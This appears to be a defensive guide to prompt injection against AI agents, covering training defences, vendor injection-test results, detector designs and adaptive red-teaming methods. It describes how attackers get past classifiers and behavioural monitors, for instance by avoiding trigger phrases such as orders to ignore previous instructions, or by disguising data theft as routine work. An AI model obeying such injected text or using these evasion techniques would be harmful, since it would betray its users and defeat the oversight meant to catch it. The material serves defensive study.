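Here p is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the good answer ten times more likely than before and the bad one ten times less likely, the loss falls to 0.49 with β at 0.1. The loss depends on the gap between the two answers, so the model learns to avoid the injected task as well as to do the real one.

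SecAlign reported attack success rates below 10%, even for attacks much more sophisticated than those in its training data. The tests used small models handling single requests, and in the hardest tests the attacker only tried to make the model print a fixed word. The results are weak evidence of how well the defense would protect an agent that makes dozens of tool calls.

*Meta SecAlign* (2025) applied the method to Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and released the weights. It added a separate input role for untrusted data, varied the position of the injection, and used the model's own answers as training targets to limit the loss of general ability. The training data contained ordinary requests, but the resistance carried over, unevenly, to agents that use tools. Gong and colleagues found this model far easier to push into a slightly wrong result than into an unrelated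 task. One plausible reason is that a false correction to an invoice's total is harder to recognise as an injection than a question about Norway.

### How Anthropic tests its 2026 models

These scores are now history, since model makers train against injection as a matter of course and current models resist the old attacks far better. The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's system cards, the long reports it publishes with each model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 appeared in July. In September Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.1, which repeats the tests with some corrections. The September tests were set up as follows:

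| Test | Scenarios | Attempts at each | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 37 | Up to 15 | 1,804 competition entries that worked on several models |
| Coding | 40 | 200 | A program trained on the same scenarios |
| Computer use, by mouse and keyboard | 14 | 200 | A program optimised on the same scenarios |
| Browser | 110 | 10 | Professional red-teamers, working against Claude Opus 4.7 |

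Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack competitions, built the benchmark with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. Gray Swan's program for the coding and computer-use tests is called Shade.

Anthropic says the Shade tests measure attackers who refine their attacks as they interact with a model. In the main coding test, though, Gray Swan trained Shade on earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. The browser attacks were also developed against an earlier model. Attacks adapted to a predecessor are harder to resist than a generic list of attacks, but easier than attacks adapted to the model being tested.

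### Results on the shared benchmark

This is the only one of the four tests that compares Anthropic's models with other companies'. The figures are the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Model | July, 28 scenarios | September, 37 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | — | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | — |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | — |
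| Gemini 3.7 Flash | — | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | — |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | — |

In September, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of the other companies' models, most of which had attack success rates between 24% and 53%. In July, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is higher than the success rate against Opus 5 when attackers had fifteen attempts.

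The gap is large, and the set-up didn't obviously favour Anthropic. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, and tested the others through their public services, which may have had some. In September Anthropic also left out any model that entrants in the competitions had attacked directly, since their entries were often tailored to it. Still, Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, and equivalent figures from its rivals are harder to find. In an outside test of GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded far more often over several turns, and VentureBeat observed that OpenAI's system card had nothing equivalent to that test.

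The two columns aren't directly comparable because the later benchmark has more scenarios and attacks and, for the first time, includes cases in which another model answered in place of the one under test. Opus 5 didn't get worse between July and September. Averages also hide differences between kinds of work. Fable 5.1's rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and zero in other tool use.

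### Coding agents and the stronger attacker

The September coding results show how much a low attack success rate can depend on the attacker used. Gray Swan ran the original Shade and then a new version trained for longer on more varied attacks. Each percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of the 40 scenarios with at least one success. All the models could reason before answering, which Anthropic calls thinking. "Probes" refers to a detector that inspects tool results before the model acts on them.

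| Model | Original attacker | Original, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31) | 2.1% (18) | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% (31) | 2.4% (20) | 86.9% (40) | 34.1% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 0.4% (11) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.1% (5) | 19.5% (36) | 15.8% (35) |

With the stronger attacker, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.7% to 90.9% on the same scenarios. Even with the detector on, that attacker got through at least once in every scenario. Anthropic reasonably calls this a highly permissive test, because the attacker practised on the scenarios it was tested on and had 200 tries at each. A real attacker doesn't usually know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. Neither figure is a forecast for any particular company, but Anthropic now plans to use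 the stronger attacker as its main coding test.

Fable 5.1's coding results mostly come from a different model. As a safeguard, Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for requests related to hacking. When it flags one, the older Claude Opus 4.8, which is less resistant to prompt injection, answers instead. In the original coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response. In the stronger test it handled about 64%, and all the successful attacks were among those requests, which implies that the attacker succeeded in nearly nine in ten of them.

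Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests in the stronger test, and none of those attacks succeeded. The result is encouraging, but those requests aren't a fair sample, because the classifier had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking, which may well have been the attacks most likely to work.

The same switching helps explain why Opus 5's rate against the original attacker was only 0.56% in July, when the test didn't include switching. In September, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of Opus 5's requests. Sonnet 5, which never hands requests to another model in this test, had the same rate in both months.

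### Computer use and browsing

Attacks did much worse here. The percentages are again shares of attempts, with the number of scenarios that had at least one success:

| Model | Computer use | Computer use, with probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2) | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 2.50% (6) | 1.93% (5) | 6.04% (18) | 0.09% (1) |
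| Opus 5 | 0.18% (1) | 0.18% (1) | 2.09% (7) | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4) | 1.46% (4) | 0.28% (2) | 0% |

Fourteen scenarios is a small sample, and Anthropic treats the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in computer use as noise. In the browser test, auto mode combines the probes with the model that reviews each action. Switching to older models affected these results too, since it happened in about 16% of Fable 5.1's browser attempts and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

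The July card had a similar browser result, with no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios when auto mode was on. Without auto mode, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, so the zero reflects the whole product, not the model alone. This evidence is too thin to support the suggestion in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* that the problem might be over. The September coding results also gave little reason for optimism about resisting persistent attackers, and Rehberger's attack had beaten auto mode in Claude Code.

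Letting a model think before it acts seems to help it resist attacks, though not in every test. The July figures couldn't show this because Gray Swan had mistakenly left thinking on in the tests labelled "without thinking". In the corrected computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.57% of attempts without thinking and 0.18% with it. Against the stronger coding attacker, thinking cut the success rate for Sonnet 5 from 40.3% to 19.5%, but attacks on Opus 5 succeeded slightly more often with it. A developer who turns thinking off to save time or money should test the application again.

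Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the newer model as more resistant than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results on every injection test included, but adds a caveat about the model's readiness to follow malicious instructions. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports progress in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 as well. Fable 5.2 succeeded Fable 5.1 in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The figures for 5.1 may not hold for 5.2, because resistance can fall from one version to the next.

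### A regression in the Fable 5 card

Resistance to prompt injection fell in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, reviewed the system card without testing the models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection, and that Anthropic disclosed this and other regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

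Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models opens its injection section by calling the Mythos models its "most resilient" to date and Fable 5 its most robust generally available model. This held on one outside benchmark, where attackers had a 4.8% chance of succeeding against Mythos 5 within 100 attempts, compared with 6.1% for its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and 9.6% for Opus 4.8.

On Anthropic's other three tests, Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview. In coding the share of successful attempts rose from zero to 0.45%, and in computer use from 0.43% to 0.82%. Anthropic reasonably warns against reading much into differences that small. The browser test is another matter:

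| Model, with thinking | No safeguards | Safeguards then in use | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |

With the safeguards Anthropic was running at the time, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded thirteen times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8, which was already generally available. That is hard to reconcile with the claim about Fable 5, at least for browsing. The card's executive summary mentions the good benchmark result and describes the model as broadly comparable to the other two, but omits the browser result.

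CAISS is therefore right about the headline. "Quietly" is a little harsh, since the text beside the browser table states that Mythos 5 with safeguards remained behind both other models. Simula's summary also omits the updated safeguards, which stopped every attack on Mythos 5 in that test. But Anthropic was still only planning to deploy them when it published the card, so they don't support a claim about the product at launch.

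The most useful figure for a company choosing a model is the one for its own kind of application, with the safeguards that application will have. Anthropic explained in June that its apps automatically switch Fable 5's flagged requests to an Opus model, but its programming interface doesn't by default. An application built on that interface may therefore behave differently from the one in the tables. The invoice assistant is closest to the tool-use scenarios, in which no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts. Those scenarios involve harms such as stolen data, deleted files and unauthorised payments, so the result doesn't establish that the model would notice an inflated total on an otherwise ordinary invoice.

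## Screening content and behaviour with detectors

Most companies can't retrain the model they build on, but they can add their own detector. Some model makers also supply detectors. Anthropic, for example, runs probes on tool results.

Detectors differ in what they examine and where they sit in the agent's loop:

| Kind | What it examines | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The wording of a text | After a tool returns the text, before the agent reads it |
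| Sanitiser | The text and the user's request | At the same point, and it passes on an edited copy |
| Hidden test | The text's effect on a separate model | At the same point |
| Behavioural check | The agent's next tool call | After the agent proposes the call, before the software runs it |

### Classifiers

A classifier scores how likely a text is to contain an injection, and the software blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's first Prompt Guard, which has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as a small chat model. Meta trained it to recognise both jailbreaks and indirect injections. PIGuard and a classifier from the security company Protect AI work similarly. Google Cloud's Model Armor offers similar screening as a service.

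### Why ordinary business text gets past a classifier

A classifier learns from labelled examples, some of which vendors collect through public attack games. Many of the attacks contain an obvious phrase, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Spotting the phrase is easier than recognising the intent behind it, and works just as well on similar test data. *InjecGuard* (2024), from the PIGuard researchers, found that Prompt Guard and Protect AI's classifier both flagged a harmless sentence containing the word "ignore".

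Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, measured how much such words matter. They ran five detectors on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, then removed the words and ran them again:

| Detector | Flagged with the words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
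| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The trigger words clearly influenced Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's classifier. They made little difference to Deepset, which flagged nearly everything with or without them. The abstract's claim that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50% is too strong. It seems to rest on a comparison with a different set of harmless prompts, of which Lakera Guard flagged 9.1%. Removing the words from otherwise identical prompts lowered Lakera Guard's flag rate by only about 11 percentage points.

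The study found a related shortcut in models trained with StruQ and SecAlign. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions from one benchmark, a Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. StruQ's training examples add the attack as a second instruction, so the model may have learned to refuse whatever comes second.

Some newer filters raise fewer false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on harmless prompts that each contained three trigger words, and the filters flagged between 0% and 10.6% of the prompts. But these filters screen for unsafe content in general, so a low false-alarm rate doesn't show that they would catch an injection.

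Li, Yu and colleagues measured false alarms, but a detector that depends on wording should also miss attacks that lack the usual phrases. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, found this when they tested Prompt Guard 2 on InjecAgent, a benchmark of about 1,000 simulated tool results, with GPT-4o as the agent. When an emphatic order to ignore all previous instructions came before the injected request, the detector cut attack success from 38.6% to 0.1%. Without that order, it cut attack success only from 34.4% to 33.8%.

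Larger models can miss such attacks too. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that got past PromptArmor, which uses a general-purpose language model to find injections and then removes them. The text presented data theft as a routine audit step after a new colleague joins the company. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's detector in a similar way.

A fraudster can send the invoice assistant a notice of new bank details that matches an honest supplier's word for word, so no detector can tell the two apart from the text alone.

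### Removing the suspect text

A sanitiser deletes the suspected injection and passes the rest of the text to the agent. Wang and colleagues built one, DataFilter, by training a small Llama model to copy text without its injected instructions. The model also receives the user's request, because some instructions in the text may be relevant to it. A trial version without the request stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but only by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction, including many harmless ones.

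The training data came from about 19,000 ordinary requests, each with a text to work on. Every text appeared once unchanged and three times with a request from another example inserted, either on its own, after an order to ignore earlier instructions, or after a fake answer to the original request. The correct output was always the genuine text. In about a third of the poisoned copies, the researchers removed some or all of the genuine text first, because early versions of the filter tended to invent an ending instead of stopping.

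With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, DataFilter cut a standard attack's success rate from 42.2% to 0.2%. The agent completed 79.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 81.4% without the filter. Against the plainly worded InjecAgent attacks that Prompt Guard 2 had missed, DataFilter cut the success rate to 2.0%. It added about half a second and less than a tenth of a cent per task. But an automated attacker that knew about the filter and kept revising its text succeeded in 83% of cases, sometimes by presenting the injection as a necessary step in the user's task.

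### Testing the text on another model

Instead of judging the wording, a detector can observe what the text does to a model. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, use a test with a known answer:

1. The software generates a random key of seven characters.
2. It tells a separate model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the suspect text.
3. If the key is missing from the model's output, the software treats the text as poisoned.

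An ordinary model often passes this test even when the text contains an injection, so Liu and colleagues trained theirs to be unusually easy to hijack. During training, a simulated attacker looks for a text x that escapes detection and still works on the application. The detector's model then learns to fail on that text:

```
attacker chooses x to maximise:  −L(key, g(test + x)) − α × L(attacker's answer, f(request + x))
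training adjusts g to minimise:  −L(key, g(test + x)) + β × L(key, g(test + clean text))
```

Here g is the detector's model, f is the application's model, and L measures how far a model is from producing the desired output. The weights α and β balance the two aims in each line. The attacker wants g to return the key, so that the injection goes undetected, while f carries out the injected task. Training teaches g to return the key when the text is clean and to omit it when the text is poisoned. The attack and training steps alternate for several rounds.

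In its developers' own tests, mostly on short texts such as phone messages and news sentences, DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. It did much worse with agents. When Wang and colleagues added it to GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 81.4% to 36.6%, while a standard attack still succeeded in 36.7% of cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, He and colleagues found a smaller drop in completed tasks, from 57.6% to 51.1%.

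Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test works less well when the attacker wants the application to do the same kind of task but get a wrong result. Spam worded to look like a normal message, for instance, may contain no instruction that could distract the detector's model from the key. A wrong account number on an invoice would pass the test for the same reason.

### Comparing what the agent does

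Behavioural checks try to identify what caused a tool call. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends little on the user's request. It runs the agent a second time on the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools. Suppose the user wants a summary of their email, and an injected instruction makes the agent forward a message to a stranger. If both runs propose forwarding it, the instruction must have come from the email. MELON records every call from the second run, because the main run may finish the user's task before it acts on the injection.

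This test can mistake legitimate instructions for attacks. If a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list, for example, the second run may follow the list too and set off an alarm. MELON has also done badly against attackers who study it, as have DataSentinel and DRIFT. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that AI coding assistants raised the success of attacks on these defences by up to 50–60%.

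AttriGuard does the reverse. It keeps the user's request and weakens the instructions in the tool results:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. A language model rewrites what the tools have returned. Structured data becomes prose, and commands become statements, so an order to send a report becomes a statement that the report should be sent.
3. The agent runs again with the same request and past actions, but with the rewritten text.
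4. If the second run proposes the same call, the software carries it out. If the second run doesn't use that tool at all, the software blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call fits the request.

A stricter setting also weakens the reasons a text gives for an action, such as a claim that a payment is required. The agent still works from the original text, because rewriting can lose details it needs. When He and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini only the rewritten text, it completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.6% in the normal setup.

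### AttriGuard's test against an adaptive attacker

No static attack on AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard with any of the four models tested. The researchers had left out 62 of the 944 attack cases. In some, the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, and in others, the user had let the untrusted text decide what to do.

They then tested AttriGuard's stricter setting against an automated attacker, in which a language model repeatedly revised the most promising injections. The attacker had a description of the defence and could see which calls it blocked. It got up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases chosen at random from AgentDojo. The table gives the share of cases in which the attack succeeded:

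| Defence | Gemini 2.5, static | Gemini 2.5, adaptive | Llama 3.3, static | Llama 3.3, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | — | — |
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 0% | 55.7% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Meta SecAlign | — | — | 1.6% | 24.6% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 0% | 9.8% |

With 500 attempts on Gemini, MELON's attack success rate rose to 90.2%, while AttriGuard's stayed at 6.6%. AttriGuard's result is good for a detector, but it represents only 4 cases out of 61, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 16%. The researchers were also testing their own system.

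Every successful attack on AttriGuard tried to get the agent to visit a particular website. A mild remark that more information was available there could be enough, because an agent might reasonably open the site to help with the user's task. The wrong account number on an invoice should get through for a similar reason, since the employee did ask for a payment and the rewriting keeps the number.

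The check roughly tripled the agent's running time, from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini.

### AgentSentry

Blocking a suspicious call can leave the user's task unfinished. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to clean the text that tools return so that the agent can continue. After each tool result, the system can rerun the agent without letting any action take effect. One rerun replaces the user's request with a question about whether the text is meant to direct the agent, which identifies suspect passages. Another keeps the request but deletes those passages. If the agent then drops its planned action, AgentSentry treats the passages as the cause, and the agent continues from the cleaned text. The system also compares successive tool results to catch injections that take effect later.

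With AgentSentry in place, none of 949 attacks succeeded on any of three models, but it intervened wrongly in 2% to 5% of ordinary tasks. The test was narrower than the number of attacks suggests, because the percentages fit only if each of the three attack styles ran in only some of AgentDojo's applications.

The same tests included AttriGuard, which intervened in 21% to 26% of ordinary tasks and let through an average of 1.5% to 7.3% of attacks, depending on the model. These figures come from a competitor's tests, which used different models and didn't apply AttriGuard's exclusions. An intervention doesn't always prevent a task from being completed. With GPT-4o, AttriGuard intervened in 26% of ordinary tasks, but the share completed fell only from 78.4% to 73.2%.

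Zhang and colleagues also designed 36 attacks against the mechanisms of their own system, AgentSentry. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, AgentSentry stopped 17. The other two supplied a false recipient as a plain fact, so there was no instruction to remove. In a separate set of longer workflows, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 harmless runs. It roughly doubled the running time of ordinary tasks.

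### Toolkits that combine detectors

Meta released LlamaFirewall, a free toolkit for protecting agents, in April 2025. The Hacker News' *Meta Launches LlamaFirewall Framework* (2025) lists its three parts:

- Prompt Guard 2 scans incoming text for jailbreaks and injections.
- Agent Alignment Checks inspects the agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has changed.
- CodeShield looks for insecure code that the agent has written.

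In the invoice assistant, Prompt Guard 2 would run on each email before the assistant reads it, and the alignment check would run before each payment. CodeShield would apply only if the assistant wrote programs.

*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, from Mozilla.ai, reports that developers train most guardrail models on an agent's inputs and outputs, not on its inner steps. The alignment check addresses this gap, but an agent's reasoning is imperfect evidence because a hijacked model may produce a plausible justification for a harmful action.

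Combining detectors also increases false alarms. If two independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts, and either can stop the agent, together they stop it on nearly 2% of them.

### When most alarms are false

Even a 1% false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones when attacks are rare. In an invented example, an application reads 1,000,000 documents, of which 0.1% are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

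| | Documents | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms (8.7%) are real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. The proportion could be even lower on the open web. If malicious pages were as rare as the eight injections per million that Khodayari and colleagues found, about one alarm in 1,300 would be real.

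What the application should do with an alarm depends on these numbers and on the harm at stake:

| Response | The 950 malicious documents | The 9,990 harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The agent never reads them | The agent can't use them, and some tasks fail |
| Ask a person | They do no harm if the person recognises the attack | The person gets more than ten false alarms for every real one |
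| Log | The agent reads them, and the attacks may succeed | Work continues, but investigators have a long list to check |

The 50 documents the detector missed get through in every case. Asking people to approve flagged documents is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because people who see mostly false alarms may start approving everything. Liu and colleagues warn that developers may eventually abandon a detector that raises too many false alarms.

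False alarms also build up within a task. If an agent reads 20 harmless documents and the detector has a 1% false-alarm rate with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. This helps explain why detectors with modest error rates can reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo, Prompt Guard 2 reduced GPT-4o's completion rate from 81.4% to 71.1%.

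How to handle alarms also depends on volume. At the invented rates, an accounts office that receives 200 documents a day would have about two false alarms a day and a malicious document every five days. An employee could check those alarms properly. A service handling millions of documents would do better to block only when the agent is about to do something serious, and log the other alarms. It could also let the agent keep reading after an alarm but prevent it from paying or sending anything for the rest of the session.

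### The case for detectors

The strongest argument for a classifier is that it works with any model, requires no redesign of the application, and adds almost no delay. In the tests by He and colleagues, agents with Prompt Guard ran slightly faster than undefended ones, partly because they had less text to process.

Classifiers also stop crude attacks. Prompt Guard 2 blocked almost every injection that began with an order to ignore previous instructions, and Google's scan of the web suggests that many real attempts are still crude. Blocking them makes attackers work harder, and the alarms can alert a security team to the attempts. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) presents its toolkit's real-time monitoring as a final layer of defence, on the grounds that no deterministic solution exists.

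Detectors that read text can also catch attacks that rules on tool calls can't. For example, a classifier or sanitiser might find the hidden text in a hotel listing before the agent reads it. MELON and AttriGuard don't offer this protection, because they compare only tool calls.

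## Testing the application against an attacker who adapts

A company that has chosen a design, restricted payments and added a detector still doesn't know whether the combination works. Somebody has to attack the finished application and keep changing the attack in response to what happens. The work goes in this order:

1. Decide what the attacker wants, what they can reach and what they know. Assume they know how the defence works.
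2. Build a test copy of the whole application.
3. Run a fixed set of known attacks to catch obvious faults.
4. Run an automated attack that learns from its failures, and ask people to attack as well.
5. Measure how many ordinary tasks the same version completes.
6. Read the successful attacks.
7. Fix the weaknesses and test again with new attacks.

### What the attacker wants, reaches and knows

The testers get a goal from each harmful path on the company's map, and each goal should be an outcome that ordinary code can check. For the invoice assistant, one goal could be a payment to an account that isn't on the supplier list, and another could be a payment larger than the purchase order. The testers may send emails and invoices, as any stranger can, but they may not edit the supplier list.

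Testers should know how the defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker has this knowledge when they attack twelve published defences, following a principle of cryptography that dates from 1883. When they trained a model to attack a defence, they gave it the methods section of the paper describing that defence. In one test against the detector MELON, knowing the design raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%. The assumption covers the design but not passwords or random keys, such as the one DataSentinel generates for each check.

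This is reasonable even for a company that keeps its defences private, because documentation and former employees can reveal the design, and an attacker can infer a good deal from what gets through.

Testing an attack goal is wasted effort if the application's design already rules it out. Nasr and colleagues left out systems with fixed plans, such as CaMeL, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their chosen scenarios. They recommend testing such systems on tasks where the agent's steps depend on what it reads. If the invoice assistant runs a fixed program, testers should try to change the amount rather than add a tool call.

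### The whole application, starting with known attacks

A model's published score can't replace a test of the application, because the same model can resist attacks in one environment and fail in another. VentureBeat compared two of Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

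The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes a competition between 21 defences that all ran on the same model, gpt-oss-20b, but differed in how they built prompts, kept track of earlier steps and interpreted the model's output. Attackers won between 5.7% and 32.2% of contests, depending on the defence. The test copy therefore needs the same prompts, tools, permissions, detectors and approval steps as the real application. It should use dummy data and have no connection to a real bank or mailbox.

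Testing starts with known attacks because they take little effort to run. If one works, something basic is wrong, such as a detector that nobody connected, but the company learns very little if they all fail. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that OpenAI's latest models have already "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests.

A strong model can also make a useless defence look good. Nasr and colleagues found that the standard attack in the AgentDojo benchmark never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, whether the model had any of seven defences or none. An attack that could revise its text succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases. Testers should run every attack with the defence on and off, and credit the defence only with the difference in success rate.

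### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. Against the invoice assistant, it would work like this:

1. **Propose:** write several versions of the text to put in an invoice.
2. **Score:** run the assistant on each version and measure how close it came to the harmful payment.
3. **Select:** keep the most promising versions.
4. **Update:** use them, and what happened to them, to produce the next batch.

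The loop needs an informative score. If the only feedback is success or failure, the search is little better than guessing until an attempt succeeds. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts attempts into four outcomes: the agent carried out the whole action, carried out part of it, noticed the attack, or ignored the text. The attacking model also receives a short explanation of each outcome, so it can respond to the cause of a failure.

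Four families of attack use this loop, and they need different things:

| Method | What the tester needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The model's weights and a lot of computing power | Slow and unreliable on text |
| Reinforcement learning | The application's outputs, a numerical score, and an attacking model to train | Needs many runs, and may learn to cheat the score |
| Search | The application's outputs, a score, and a capable model to write variations | Can stop improving early |
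| People | A usable interface, quick feedback, time and a reason to try | Expensive, and skill varies widely |

A gradient attack calculates which changes to individual tokens would make the target output more likely, then swaps those tokens. The best-known version takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise about 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend the other three methods. A company that rents its model through an API normally can't run a gradient attack on it.

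Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model's weights to make it better at attacking. Nasr and colleagues gave the model five tries per session, with feedback after each, and ran 32 sessions for every test case. They used a model without safety training because one that refuses to write attacks is of little use.

A search attack improves the collection of texts without changing the attacking model. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the attacking model wrote eight new candidates at a time, and a second model rated each from 1 to 10. The search kept strong candidates of different lengths and styles so that the collection didn't fill up with copies of one idea. The limit was 800 queries per case, but progress usually stopped after 100 to 200.

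More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking the agent. They could see its reasoning and tool calls after each attempt. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep experimenting after their first success. In each of 29 scenarios that the people and the search attack both faced, at least one person succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them.

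That comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. OpenAI has since trained a dedicated attacking model, GPT-Red, so automated attacks may now compare better with human ones. Using both is still worthwhile, because people can try strategies that an attacking model would refuse to write.

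### How a weak attacker flatters the defence

Testers can follow the whole procedure and still get a reassuring answer because their attacker was poor. Chen and colleagues measured what each part of their attack contributed, on InjecAgent cases that would cause direct harm. The target was an undefended open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B:

| Attack | Success, share of cases |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% |
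| Plain request, refined over several tries | 18.3% |
| Known disguises, without refinement | 24.2% |
| Known disguises, refined over several tries | 66.7% |

A tester who used only refinement, or only the known disguises, would have found roughly a third of the vulnerable cases.

The choice of attacking model also matters. In Jain and colleagues' main test, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 16.8% of its contests as the attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. Together they found about twice as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, though in three times as many contests. A company that can afford it should use more than one attacking model.

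### What further rounds found in 21 scenarios

Jain and colleagues designed that test to measure what an attacker gains from trying again. Each of its 21 scenarios gives a model a job, such as assessing a supplier or drafting replies to support tickets, and lets the attacker write part of what the model reads. Three models each served as both attacker and defender, and every pairing went through each scenario five times, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds per contest and could see its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback, while the defender started afresh each round.

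The table shows the share of contests in which the attacker had succeeded by a given round:

| Rounds allowed | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The overall rate was still rising at round 15, so the last row isn't a ceiling. (These are revised figures. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Jain and colleagues gave 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds.)

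Extra attempts alone don't explain the increase. On three of the scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but no record of them won none. The sample is small, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The defender's memory also affects the results. In another test on three scenarios, attackers won 57.4% of contests when the defender started afresh each round and 31.5% when it remembered the earlier rounds. Testers should give the defender the same memory it has in the real application. If the invoice assistant starts a new session every morning, it won't remember yesterday's failed attack.

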